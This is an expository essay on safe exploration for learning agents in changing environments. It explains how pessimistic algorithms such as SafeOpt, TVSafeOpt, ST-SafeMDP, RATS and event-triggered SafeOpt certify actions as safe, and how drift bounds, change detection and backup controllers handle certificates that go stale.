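# Stale safety certificates for pessimistic agents in changing environments

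## How a pessimistic agent certifies actions as safe, and how a certificate goes out of date

Safe exploration is the problem of learning by trial and error when some trials could do damage. For example, a badly chosen controller setting can crash a robot, and a doctor who tries out variants of a treatment can harm the patient. One much-studied solution is to make the agent, the system that learns and acts, pessimistic. The agent works out the worst plausible result of each action given its data, and takes the action only if that result is acceptable. An action that passes this test has a safety certificate, which is a conclusion from past data that the action meets a safety limit with high probability.

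An action that was safe when the agent collected its data may be dangerous now, because motors wear and patients recover. A certificate is stale if the agent still relies on it after the conditions it was based on have changed. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema et al., 2026) similarly notes that any data set the agent has collected "can become stale" once the quantity being measured varies with time.

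### The test for a single action

Suppose an agent is tuning a quadcopter's controller. Let c(x) be the safety margin of a flight with controller setting x, so that x is safe if c(x) ≥ 0. The agent does not know c and can learn about it only by flying with a setting x and taking a measurement, y = c(x) + noise.

The agent uses its readings to compute a lower confidence bound ℓ(x), the lowest value of c(x) that is plausible given the data, at a chosen confidence level. It admits x only if ℓ(x) ≥ 0. If the best estimate of c(x) is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 0.4 either way, the bound is 0.1, so x passes with a margin of 0.1 above the limit. If the uncertainty is 0.6, the bound is −0.1 and x fails. The safe set is all the settings that currently pass.

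Under the rule, the agent treats an untested setting as dangerous, even if it is harmless. But if the agent may take only certified actions, and only readings can produce certificates, it is hard to see how it could ever try anything new.

### SafeOpt, step by step

The standard solution is to assume that similar actions have similar results. SafeOpt, introduced by Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, makes this assumption, and most later methods for safe tuning follow it. In the original version, a single unknown function measures both how good and how safe an action is, and the agent must keep that function above a threshold. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) separates the reward, which the agent maximizes, from one or more safety functions, which it must keep at or above 0.

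The agent starts from an initial safe set S₀, which someone has to supply but which can be very modest. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Settings that barely move the arm are safe to start from, even though they do not solve the task.

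Next the agent needs a way to draw conclusions about settings it has not tried. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over whole functions. Before any readings arrive, the agent supposes that c is some smooth curve, and a function k(x, x′), the kernel, states how strongly the values at two settings go together: strongly for close neighbours, hardly at all for remote settings. After t readings the model gives, for every setting x, a best estimate μₜ(x) and a standard deviation sₜ(x):

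μₜ(x) = kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ yₜ

sₜ²(x) = k(x, x) − kₜ(x)ᵀ (Kₜ + σ²I)⁻¹ kₜ(x)

Here yₜ lists the readings, σ² is the noise variance, I is the identity matrix, Kₜ holds the kernel values between all pairs of settings already tried, and kₜ(x) holds the kernel values between x and each of those settings.

As an example of the formulas, suppose the kernel gives each setting a variance of 1 before any data, the noise variance is 0.1, and the first flight returns a reading of 2. At the tested setting, the estimate becomes 1.82 with a standard deviation of 0.30. At a close neighbour, with a kernel value of 0.9, the estimate is 1.64 and the standard deviation is 0.51. At a remote setting, with a kernel value of 0.2, the estimate is 0.36 and the standard deviation is 0.98. If the agent sets its lower bound two standard deviations below the estimate, the bounds are 1.22, 0.61 and −1.60. The flight therefore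 certifies the tested setting and its neighbour, but not the remote setting.

Two standard deviations is a convenient figure, and a proof needs more care. SafeOpt requires a multiplier βₜ large enough that the interval μₜ(x) ± βₜsₜ(x) contains the true c(x) for every setting and at every round simultaneously, with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the risk the user accepts. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give the form most common in the analysis of such algorithms:

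βₜ = B + R √(2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

R describes the size of the noise, γₜ₋₁ is the most that t − 1 readings could reveal about the function, and B is an upper limit on the function's complexity, under a measure defined by the kernel. B is the weak point because, as Fiedler and colleagues point out, reasonable prior knowledge rarely yields a value for it. They add that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants had replaced the formula with a rule of thumb and so lost the guarantee. A certificate can therefore be unsound when the agent issues it, even if the environment never changes.

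SafeOpt then uses similarity a second time to enlarge the safe set. It assumes that c is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most a known constant Lₓ per unit of distance between settings. (Plain L is used below for change over time.) If ℓₜ(x) is the current lower bound at a certified setting x, then c(x′) is at least ℓₜ(x) − Lₓ·d(x, x′) for a setting x′ at distance d(x, x′). The new safe set Sₜ contains every x′ for which this bound is at least 0 for some x in the old safe set. If ℓₜ(x) = 0.6 and Lₓ = 2, every setting within a distance of 0.3 from x becomes safe to try.

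It remains to choose the next trial. Two groups of certified settings are worth the effort:

- Maximizers are settings that could still turn out to be the best, because the top of their reward interval lies at or above the highest guaranteed reward in the safe set.
- Expanders are settings that could enlarge the safe set: if the safety measure at x turned out to be as high as its upper bound allows, the Lipschitz step would certify at least one new neighbour.

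The agent tries the action with the widest interval in the two groups, adds the reading to its data and starts the next round. It uses pessimistic estimates to limit which actions it may try, then judges optimistically which of those are worth trying.

Sui and colleagues prove that, if the assumptions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ every action the agent takes is safe, and after a finite number of rounds it knows an action within a chosen tolerance of the best one it could have reached safely. That action may not be the best overall, because the agent can only extend its certificates outward from where it began and so never reaches a good region that lies behind a belt of dangerous settings.

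They also tested the algorithm on two collections of real data. In the first, it recommended films from a set of 1,682 to users whose ratings were already recorded, with the mean rating as the safety threshold. In the second, it chose electrode configurations for stimulating the injured spinal cords of rats, using data from 351 recorded stimulations. SafeOpt very rarely chose anything below the threshold, whereas a standard algorithm without the safety rule soon did. Both tests used recorded data, so they could not include a viewer's tastes changing or a spinal cord responding differently after weeks of treatment.

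### Where the fixed world comes in

The confidence statement is about a single function c and assumes stationarity, meaning that c does not change while the agent learns. The only randomness is the noise in the readings. SafeOpt relies on stationarity in two places.

The conspicuous one is a step that the account above passed over. SafeOpt does not use the latest interval as it stands. It keeps the overlap of all the intervals so far, and reads the bounds off that overlap. As a formula, which *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021) sets out, the lower bound is

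ℓₜ(x) = max(ℓₜ₋₁(x), μₜ₋₁(x) − βₜsₜ₋₁(x))

so it can rise and can never fall. Sui and colleagues introduce the overlap "for technical reasons". Baumann and colleagues state the reason outright: SafeOpt requires that the safe set does not shrink. A certificate, once earned, is permanent.

In a fixed world this is sound. Suppose early readings put c(x) between 0.4 and 1.0, and a few later readings that are low by chance move the interval to between 0.2 and 0.8. If both intervals contain the truth, it lies between 0.4 and 0.8, so the agent can safely keep 0.4 as its lower bound. But if the world changes and the later interval runs from −0.5 to 0.1, the two intervals no longer overlap. The formula then keeps the lower bound at 0.4 while the upper bound drops to 0.1. The lower bound is now above the upper bound, which is a contradiction, yet the setting keeps its certificate. In a fixed world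 such a contradiction has a probability of at most δ, and the published procedure has no step for dealing with it.

Some variants drop the overlap or the Lipschitz step. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) certifies settings from the confidence bounds alone. *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2024) uses a form of this rule that counts every setting whose current lower bound clears the limit as safe. Without the overlap, certificates can lapse, but the benefit is limited because the formulas for μₜ and sₜ don't include when each reading was taken, so a reading from the first day weighs as much as one from this morning.

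In the same model as before, with a noise variance of 0.1 and a bound two standard deviations below the estimate, suppose nine flights with one setting each return 0.6. The lower bound is then 0.38. Something breaks, the true value falls to −0.4, and each further flight returns −0.4. After the first of these flights, the bound is still 0.30. The standard deviation has even gone down, because it depends on where the agent has taken readings, not on their values. The setting is still certified after seven unsafe flights and loses its certificate after the eighth. It would have kept the certificate for longer if there had been more good flights before the break.

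Recent work on more ambitious problems has the same structure. In *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025) let an agent learn how a drone or a racing car responds to its controls while controlling it. The agent keeps a set of all the models of the vehicle that its data have not ruled out, and acts only on plans that are safe under every one of them. A model stays in the set only if it fits the confidence bounds from every past update. The method assumes that the vehicle's true response does not change. If it did change, the correct model might be one the agent had already discarded, and a plan that is safe under every remaining model would no longer be guaranteed to be safe.

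### When actions have after-effects

In SafeOpt, one trial does not affect the next. When actions do affect later choices, researchers use a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability p(s′|s, a) of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

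The constrained form adds a cost to each step and a limit d on a policy's expected total cost. The policy's safety measure is d minus that expected total, and it must not fall below 0. This requirement is weaker than SafeOpt's. For example, a policy that incurs no cost in nine episodes and a cost of 100 in the tenth meets a limit of 10 on average. *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes such expected constraints from hard constraints, which must hold at every time step. Prajapat and colleagues also note that methods for the constrained problem typically ensure the safety of the final learned policy, but not of the agent's behaviour during learning.

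The assumption of a fixed world appears here too, as fixed probabilities, costs and limits. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption by letting each of these quantities depend on a label for the current conditions, so even the limit d may change. In one test, a simulated running robot must stay below a set speed, and it loses or regains a leg every million time steps. The agent is told when conditions change, so it doesn't have to detect the change itself, which is one of the harder parts of the problem.

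### How much the world changes, and what changes it

No method can guarantee safety if the environment can change arbitrarily. Holzapfel and colleagues call the search for advance guarantees under such change ill-posed. A guarantee therefore has to assume some limit on change that the data can't supply, and this limit is usually stated in one of three ways.

A drift bound L limits how much the safety measure c can change in one time step: |c(x, t + 1) − c(x, t)| ≤ L for every x. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* (Li, Zagorowska and colleagues, 2024) uses a drift bound that may differ from step to step. Drift bounds suit gradual changes such as wear or a slow change in temperature.

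A dwell time is the minimum time the world stays fixed between two abrupt changes. It suits a machine that switches between modes of operation, and it does not limit the size of each change.

A variation budget V caps the total change over the whole run. Each step contributes the largest change that any setting undergoes in that step, and these contributions must sum to at most V. The change can be spread over the run in any way.

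These assumptions are not interchangeable. Suppose an action has a margin of 0.4 in a run of 1,000 steps. Under a drift bound of 0.001 per step, the margin is guaranteed to last 400 steps, and the agent can calculate when the certificate expires. The drift bound also implies a budget of 1 for the run, but the budget alone is a weaker assumption. It allows the margin to drop by 0.4 at the next step and further after that, so it does not guarantee how long any certificate will last. With a dwell time of 100 steps, the environment changes only about ten times, but any change may invalidate every certificate at once. The agent can rely on the stable period after a change only if it knows the change has just happened.

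*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) separates passive change, which external factors cause, from active change, which the agent causes, and allows for a hybrid of the two. Changes in the weather are passive. In real use, the spinal stimulation in the SafeOpt experiments would cause active change, since the therapy is meant to alter the patient. The Mars rover that Coursey and colleagues use to motivate their work undergoes both kinds of change, because its parts degrade with age and presumably also with the way it drives.

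The origin of the change matters because engineers usually estimate a drift bound or a dwell time by watching the system for a while. If the agent's own actions cause part of the change, an estimate made under one policy may not hold under another, and testing whether an action is still safe may also help make it less safe.

### Gaining certificates and losing them

In a fixed world, every certificate the agent earns is permanent, so the safe set never shrinks (S₀ ⊆ S₁ ⊆ S₂ ⊆ …) and caution only slows the agent down. In a changing world, the agent must be able to lose certificates as well as gain them, but methods that assume a fixed world give it no sound way to revoke them. Holzapfel and colleagues found in tests on real quadcopters that this omission can lead to failure.

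An agent that gives up certificates too slowly does harm, but if it gives them up too readily, it ends up with no actions it is allowed to take. Li and colleagues let the safe set shrink, and observe that it may become empty, either because no safe action is left or because the bounds have become too conservative to certify one. Their algorithm then stops, which may not be possible or safe for a chemical plant in operation or a drone in the air.

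What the agent should do therefore depends on two questions of fact. The first is whether a dangerous change will show in the data before it does harm. The agent gets readings only from the actions it takes, so if an action it has not used for a while becomes dangerous, the data may not show it. If the action in current use becomes dangerous, the first sign may be the accident. The safety proof of Holzapfel and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that every relevant change is detected and that the setting in use at that moment does not bring the system down.

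The other question is whether the agent can renew its certificates fast enough by re-testing, which means taking a certified action again. Each trial renews one action's certificate and helps its close neighbours, while the certificates of all the others keep ageing. Whether the agent can keep up depends on how many actions it tries to keep available, how much each trial reveals and how fast the environment changes. Tomashevskiy (2026) proposes in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* that keeping up should itself count as a matter of safety, since a region may become unsafe merely because the agent cannot adapt to it in time.

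There are four views on how an agent should handle certificates that may go out of date. The first is that every certificate should weaken with age at a known rate and lapse when its margin is used up. The second is that the agent should keep its certificates until new readings contradict them, then switch to a backup controller, a known and usually mediocre policy that its designers assume is safe in every condition. The third is that some violations will occur while the agent adapts, and it should keep their total under a cap. The fourth is that the agent should plan for the worst world its data have not ruled out, and ask a mentor (a person or a trusted policy) whenever that worst case looks too bad.

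## The view that every certificate should weaken at a known rate

Under a drift bound L, a safety measure c(x) that is at least 0.5 now will still be at least 0.5 − L one step later. The agent can conclude this without taking a new reading or detecting a change. It subtracts L from its lower confidence bound at every step and gives up the action once the bound falls below the safety threshold.

If the drift bound is correct, this rule is hard to fault. It protects an agent that returns to an action after weeks without new data about it. Since the agent knows each certificate's expiry date in advance, it can also schedule a re-test in time. A method that waits for signs of change may collect them by taking actions that have already become dangerous.

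### TVSafeOpt

Li and colleagues built this rule into SafeOpt and named the result TVSafeOpt, for "time-varying". It only needs to be given settings that are safe at the start, whereas some earlier safe tuning methods that also modelled change over time needed settings that stay safe throughout the run.

Its Gaussian process describes a function of both setting and time, so the kernel compares pairs, k((x, t), (x′, t′)). This kernel is often the product of a kernel for settings and a kernel for times, where the time kernel falls from 1 towards 0 as the times move apart. An old reading then counts for less, just as a reading at a remote setting does. In the earlier example, a single flight returned a reading of 2 and gave the tested setting a lower bound of 1.22. As the reading ages, that bound falls to 0.61 when the time kernel reaches 0.9, and to zero when the time kernel reaches about 0.76.

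The agent also carries its intervals forward from step to step. Let Qₖ(x) be the interval that the model gives for c(x) at step k, and let Cₖ(x) be the interval on which the agent relies. SafeOpt takes the overlap of Cₖ₋₁(x) and Qₖ(x). TVSafeOpt first widens the old interval by L on each side, an operation written ⊕:

Cₖ(x) = (Cₖ₋₁(x) ⊕ [−L, L]) ∩ Qₖ(x)

The lower bound ℓₖ(x) is therefore the larger of ℓₖ₋₁(x) − L and the lower end of Qₖ(x), so it can fall, unlike SafeOpt's bound.

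The rule for the safe set then subtracts L again. With Lₓ as the limit on how fast c changes between settings, a setting x′ belongs to Sₖ if some x in Sₖ₋₁ satisfies

ℓₖ(x) − Lₓ·d(x, x′) − L ≥ 0

The extra L allows for one more step of change before the agent acts on the certificate. If no setting passes, the algorithm terminates.

Suppose a setting has a lower bound of 0.5 and a drift bound L of 0.05, the agent takes no new readings, and the model's own interval is too wide to help. After nine steps the lower bound has fallen to 0.05. Subtracting L once more leaves exactly 0, so the setting still passes. At the tenth step the lower bound is 0, the test gives −0.05, and the certificate lapses. If the agent had re-tested the setting at step six and obtained a new lower bound of 0.45, the certificate would have lasted eight steps from that point.

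### What the theorems promise

The safety theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in every safe set is safe. The proof uses a confidence multiplier for which, with that probability, all the model's intervals contain the true value. If Cₖ₋₁(x) contained the true value at step k − 1, the widened interval contains it at step k, because the value cannot have moved by more than L. The new interval Qₖ(x) also contains it, so the overlap of the two does as well. Every lower bound is therefore valid, and the two subtractions in the safe-set rule account for the distance between settings and the next step of change. The argument needs correct values for L and Lₓ, a valid multiplier and a safe starting set, but it does not require the agent to detect changes.

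The optimality theorem is much narrower. It gives no guarantee about reward until the problem has become stationary, when TVSafeOpt can find a nearly optimal setting among those it can safely reach. The agent keeps subtracting L even then, because it cannot tell that the change has stopped. As long as its bounds are valid, a setting with a true margin below L can never hold a certificate, so TVSafeOpt may settle on a worse setting than SafeOpt would find in the same stationary problem.

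### The two experiments

Evidence about performance while the environment is still changing therefore has to come from tests. Li and colleagues report that TVSafeOpt performed well under such change, on synthetic data and in a realistic case study on gas compressors.

A good result supports the safety theorem only if the test met the theorem's conditions. The proof depends on subtracting Lipschitz constants, so it would not cover a version of the algorithm without them, in which only the kernel would make a certificate age. Success with that version would be evidence that making certificates age helps in practice, but it would not confirm the guarantee.

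### Places that stop being safe

TVSafeOpt treats each trial as separate. A mobile robot has a further problem, because it may be in a safe place that is about to become dangerous, with no safe way out. Wachi, Kajino and Munawar (2018) studied this problem in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes with Time-Variant Safety*, using the example of a solar-powered lunar rover. Light near the Moon's poles changes greatly over time, and a rover without light loses power.

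Their algorithm, ST-SafeMDP, works in a Markov decision process where the robot's moves have fixed, known results but the safety of each place varies with time. It uses a Gaussian process over space and time, a limit on how fast safety changes from place to place, and a bound on how fast it drifts over time. A place counts as safe at the next step if its lower bound on safety, minus the maximum drift in one step, still clears the threshold.

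In a fixed world, a robot avoids traps by entering only places from which it can get back to places already known to be safe. When safety changes over time, those places may no longer be safe by the time the robot returns. ST-SafeMDP therefore requires that the robot can move on to a place that will be safe one step later. This condition is circular because the safe set at one step depends on the safe set at the next. Wachi and colleagues avoid this by subtracting two steps of drift from the latest bounds and counting a place as safe only if it still passes.

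Suppose the drift bound is 0.1 per step and the robot is considering a place with a current margin of 0.15. The guaranteed margin is 0.05 on arrival and −0.05 one step later. The robot may enter only if it can leave at once for a place with a current margin of at least 0.2, which will still be safe when it gets there. Among the places it may enter, the robot prefers those that could enlarge the safe set, and then those with a high estimate and a wide interval. It prefers a high estimate because a place with plenty of margin is likely to remain safe for longer.

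Wachi and colleagues proved that the robot enters only safe places with probability at least 1 − δ. They then ran ST-SafeMDP in 100 randomly generated grids of 20 by 20 places, and in a simulation of a lunar region about a kilometre square. For comparison, they ran a version that ignored time and one whose kernel included space and time but no term for their interaction.

| | Failures, 100 grids | Safe places found, grids | Unsafe actions, Moon | Safe places found, Moon |
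|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-SafeMDP | 0 | 43% | 0 | 24% |
| Space and time separate | 25 | 36% | 14 | 22% |
| Time ignored | 36 | 28% | 17 | 21% |

In both tests, every place that ST-SafeMDP declared safe was safe. In the lunar test, only 72% of the places that the version ignoring time declared safe were safe. ST-SafeMDP also found more of the safe places than its rivals. An ageing rule evidently does not always reduce coverage, since an agent with an outdated model also fails to recognize places that have become safe.

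The conditions were favourable, though. Wachi and colleagues built the lunar environment from five images and interpolated linearly between them, so no shadow could appear suddenly between two images. They also state that they do not deal with hazards that emerge suddenly from one step to the next. In both tests they used a fixed value in place of the multiplier the theorem requires, so the proof does not strictly apply to the runs.

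The grids did not strictly satisfy the drift bound either. At each step, the safety of a place changed by up to 0.1 times its initial value, while the algorithm assumed a maximum change of 0.1. A place that started at 2 could therefore change by 0.2, twice the assumed limit. ST-SafeMDP still had no failures, which suggests that the rule can tolerate a modest error in L when the agent's other margins are large.

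### Planning for the worst drift ahead

An agent that knows the world exactly as it is now can use the same arithmetic to calculate how bad things could become by the time its plan is complete. Lecarpentier and Rachelson (2019), in *Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes, a Worst-Case Approach using Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a planner on this principle. At every decision, the planner receives an accurate model of the present, which they call a snapshot, but no information about how the model will change.

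The reward for any given transition is assumed to change by at most Lᵣ per step, and the probabilities of arriving in each state by at most Lₚ per step in Wasserstein distance. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves. Together, the two bounds imply that the expected reward of an action changes by at most L_R = Lᵣ + Lₚ per step.

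The planner, called RATS (Risk-Averse Tree-Search), builds a tree of possible futures. At each decision, it picks the action with the highest value. After each action, it assumes the environment has drifted in the most harmful way the bounds allow. For a step n moves ahead, it reduces the expected reward by n·L_R and shifts probability towards the worst next state. If an action's expected reward is 0.8 now and L_R is 0.1, the planner uses a reward of 0.5 for that action three moves ahead. If an action now always leads to a good state, a bad state lies one unit away and Lₚ is 0.1, the planner assumes that three moves ahead the action has a 30% chance of leading to the bad state.

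Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested RATS on a small grid with a goal on each side, holes in between, and a shorter route to the goal on the right. At first every move succeeds. Over time, the agent becomes more likely to slip sideways on one or both of the bridges to the goals, and a parameter controls which side is affected more. A planner that assumed current conditions were permanent always went right, which worked well when the left bridge became slippery and badly when the right one did. RATS always went left at the start, since slipping on the right-hand route would have been riskier, and its results varied less. It also had the best average over the worst 5% of outcomes, ahead of even a planner given the exact future changes, because that planner maximized the average result at the risk of some bad ones.

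The method has three limitations as an answer to stale certificates. The experiment gives the agent a perfect snapshot of the present at every step, so it does not test whether the agent could keep its knowledge up to date. RATS also maximizes the worst-case reward without a separate safety limit, so it will still choose an option when every option could end in a hole. Finally, the computation grows exponentially with the number of moves the planner looks ahead. In the test, the planner looked six moves ahead on a tiny grid, and Lecarpentier and Rachelson call the algorithm computationally intensive.

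The formula for shifting probability, which they present as the exact worst case, also has a problem. It moves the same fraction of probability away from every state, but taking it all from one state may do more harm. For example, suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Both are worth 1, and the worst state is worth 0 and lies at distance 1 from A and 10 from B. If the drift so far allows 0.5 units of work, the environment can move all of A's probability to the worst state, and the expected value falls to 0.5. The formula moves about 9% from each and gives 0.91. A planner that uses it can therefore be less cautious than its own assumptions require.

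Tomashevskiy raises a different objection, that such a framework reacts to change rather than predicting it. If the agent could learn the direction of the drift, it would not have to prepare for drift in every direction.

### When the course of the change is known

In some problems, the designers know how conditions will change. In *Stochastic Barrier Certificates in the Presence of Dynamic Obstacles*, Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2026) consider a system with random disturbances that shares its space with moving obstacles. They assume a known rule that gives each obstacle's next position from its current one.

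The method uses a barrier function B, which assigns a risk score to every state. The score is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state and is at most α in every starting state. If the expected score rises by at most β per step, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least 1 − (α + βH). With α = 0.01, β = 0.001 and H = 100, that probability is at least 0.89. So even with fixed obstacles, a barrier certificate weakens at a known rate of β for each additional step it has to cover.

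With a single function for the whole period, β must be large enough for the most dangerous step. Mazouz and colleagues allow a separate function and allowance βᵢ for each step, so the bound becomes 1 − (α + β₁ + … + β_H). If the obstacle is close for only 20 of the 100 steps and the allowance can be 0 for the rest, the guaranteed probability rises from 0.89 to 0.97. In their tests on nonlinear systems, the time-varying certificates gave tighter bounds than earlier methods.

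They also describe an alternative that treats the obstacles' positions as part of the system's state. The unsafe region is then fixed, so an ordinary barrier function is enough. But every obstacle adds dimensions to the problem, and the search for a suitable function soon becomes intractable.

A time-varying barrier certificate accounts for an obstacle's expected movement, so it does not go stale until the obstacle moves differently. This relies on a much stronger assumption than a drift bound, which allows movement in any direction as long as it is slow enough.

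### Where the drift bound comes from

All these guarantees depend on numbers that someone has to supply. Even Lₓ, the limit on change between settings, is difficult to supply, and Stenger and colleagues remark that finding an upper bound for it in practice is "not trivial". It can be done in some cases. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) describes using a real test vehicle to tune a steering-related controller that keeps the car on its planned trajectory. The safety guarantee assumes a known Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise, and under those assumptions it holds with certainty, not just with high probability.

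The drift bound is harder to check than Lₓ. An engineer can test Lₓ by comparing readings at two neighbouring settings, but cannot take next month's readings now to find out how fast the system will be changing then. Lecarpentier and Rachelson write that "no exploration is allowed along the temporal axis".

Past data give only limited help in estimating the maximum drift rate. Suppose the true drift is 0.001 per step and the noise variance is 0.1, as in the earlier examples. Two readings one step apart will typically differ by about 0.45 because of noise alone, 450 times the drift. Averaging over a long period reduces the noise, but it gives the average rate of change, and the guarantee depends on the maximum. A system that is still for 999 steps and moves by 1 in the next has the same average drift as one that moves by 0.001 at every step.

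A designer can also build expectations about change into the kernel. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) does this for a group of agents that each tune a controller. Each agent models its neighbours' settings but not those of more distant agents, so its reward function appears to change over time as the distant agents adjust their settings. In one example, the reward changed fairly smoothly near the beginning and end of tuning, and the paper's time kernel reflects this pattern. The agent then uses the kernel to predict one step ahead. Such a kernel makes better use of what the designer knows than a single number L, but the pattern still comes from past behaviour, and a different group of agents might not follow it.

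### A jump larger than the bound

If the world changes by more than L in a single step, the proof no longer applies. The widening rule can also slow the agent's response. Suppose a setting has a lower bound of 0.4 and a drift bound of 0.05, then something breaks and the model's next interval runs from −0.5 to 0.1. The widened old interval starts at 0.35, so the two do not overlap. The formula takes the larger of the two lower bounds, 0.35, and the setting passes the test. If later intervals are equally low, the bound still falls by only 0.05 per step, and the setting keeps its certificate for seven steps after the break.

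This is an improvement over SafeOpt, which would have kept the certificate permanently. But the agent keeps using the setting even though it has data showing that something is wrong. The designer could treat two intervals that don't overlap as an alarm and discard the old data, as the event-triggered methods do. This would combine a drift bound with change detection, so the designer could no longer claim that safety does not depend on detecting the change.

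In *Barrier-Certified Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Brushbot Navigation*, Ohnishi, Wang and colleagues (2018) consider robots whose response to their controls may change because an actuator fails, a battery degrades or a sudden disturbance occurs. They argue that safety violations are inevitable if the robot has no model of such changes, and that the aim should be to bring it back to safety.

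They also use a barrier function, B, but theirs is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The controller must choose actions so that B changes by at least −η·B in each step, where η is between 0 and 1. B can then shrink but not become negative if the robot is in a safe state, and has to rise if the robot is in an unsafe one. If η = 0.5 and B starts at −0.8, B must reach at least −0.4 after one step and −0.2 after two.

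This works only if the robot can predict the effects of its actions, and the change has disrupted that ability. The robot therefore keeps updating its model, and the proof of recovery depends on conditions on how it learns. Ohnishi and colleagues tested the method in simulations of a quadcopter and on a real robot. Their guarantee is useful when a violation does limited harm, such as when a robot strays outside its permitted area, but not when the first violation destroys the robot.

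### A bound that is too cautious

An engineer who is unsure about the drift bound L can choose a high value, but certificates then expire much sooner. With a lower bound of 0.5 and a drift bound of 0.005, a certificate lasts 99 steps without new data. If the engineer multiplies the drift bound by ten to be safe, it lasts nine. The agent must then re-test each setting about ten times as often, so it can keep correspondingly fewer certificates valid. Settings it cannot re-test in time drop out of the safe set, and the agent can no longer use them to certify their neighbours. Eventually the set may be empty even though many settings are still safe.

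A single L also has to cover the setting that changes fastest. If one controller setting wears a motor heavily and the others do not, they all lose their certificates at the rate that setting requires. Separate drift bounds for different settings would avoid this, but the engineer would have to justify many numbers instead of one. TVSafeOpt allows the bound to vary from step to step, which helps if the engineer knows when change is likely, such as while a machine is warming up.

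No value of L works well for a system that barely changes for long periods and then breaks. To cover a jump of 0.8, L must be at least 0.8, and then only settings with a true margin of 0.8 or more can be certified, even immediately after a test. An L small enough to leave the agent a useful range of actions does not cover the jump. For a snapped propeller, the agent therefore needs either enough margin to survive the break or a way to find out about it.

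## The view that the data will show when the world has changed

If a quadcopter has held its course for weeks and then flies far off it, the agent can tell that something is wrong without a drift bound. On the second view, the agent relies on such evidence and does not weaken its certificates until the evidence appears.

The case for this view is that engineers rarely know a drift bound, and that constant caution is wasteful when the world changes only occasionally. The certificate in the earlier example, which lasts nine steps without new data, needs about 100 re-tests in 1,000 steps even if nothing changes.

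Drift bounds are even less useful for policies, because small changes in the environment add up over an episode. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, calculated how much a policy's expected total reward can change from one episode to the next. Let γ be the discount factor, so that each reward counts γ times as much as one a step earlier, and let R be the largest size a reward can have. If an action's transition probabilities change by at most ε_P in total and its expected reward by at most ε_R, the drift bound for the policy is

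L = γR·ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, R = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and ε_R = 0, L is 9.9 per episode. The total reward must lie between −100 and 100, so after about twenty episodes the bound no longer rules anything out. Chandak and colleagues also give an example in which the change is exactly as large as the formula allows, so no general formula based on the same quantities could be tighter.

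### A trigger that resets the agent

Event-Triggered SafeOpt (ETSO), an algorithm by Holzapfel and colleagues, runs SafeOpt and compares each reading with the model's prediction. It suits a system that switches abruptly between modes and stays in each for at least a dwell time. The designer does not have to specify which properties of the system might change or provide a sensor for them.

Suppose the agent tries setting x and gets the reading y. The model predicted μ(x) with a standard deviation of s(x), and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The trigger fires if

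|y − μ(x)| > a·(s(x) + σ), where a = √(2 ln(2pₙ/δ_B))

Here n is the number of steps since the last reset, δ_B is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and the pₙ are positive numbers whose reciprocals sum to 1, such as π²n²/6. The multiplier a therefore grows slowly with time. If the model is right and nothing changes, the probability that the trigger never fires is at least 1 − δ_B. The formula does not limit how many real changes the trigger may miss.

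In the earlier example, a setting returned 0.6 on nine flights and −0.4 on every flight after something broke. If ETSO monitors these flights with δ_B = 0.1, then at the tenth flight, a is about 4.0, s(x) is 0.10 and σ is 0.32, so the threshold is about 1.7. The reading differs from the prediction by only 0.99, so the trigger does not fire. It will not fire on later flights either, because each bad reading pulls the prediction closer to −0.4 while the noise alone keeps the threshold above 1.2.

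Holzapfel and colleagues recognized that the theoretical threshold could miss changes in later rounds. In their implementation, they multiply the model's part of the threshold by 3/4 and the noise part by 1/4. In the example, this lowers the threshold to 0.63 and the trigger fires on the first bad flight, but the guarantee against false alarms no longer holds. At that stage of the example, ordinary noise would set off the alarm about once in eighteen flights even if nothing had broken.

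When the trigger fires, the agent discards all its data except the latest reading and flies once with the backup controller. It then sets a new safety limit slightly below the backup's result and restarts SafeOpt from there. Because the limit depends on the backup's result, the agent will accept worse flights from other settings if the change has made the backup controller fly worse.

The safety corollary rests on two assumptions. First, the backup controller must keep the system stable in every mode, with some margin. Second, the trigger must detect every change that matters for performance, and the setting in use when the change happens must not make the system fail. The proof is then short. SafeOpt is safe until the change, the system survives the change, the agent switches to a controller that is safe in the new mode, and SafeOpt is safe again from then on.

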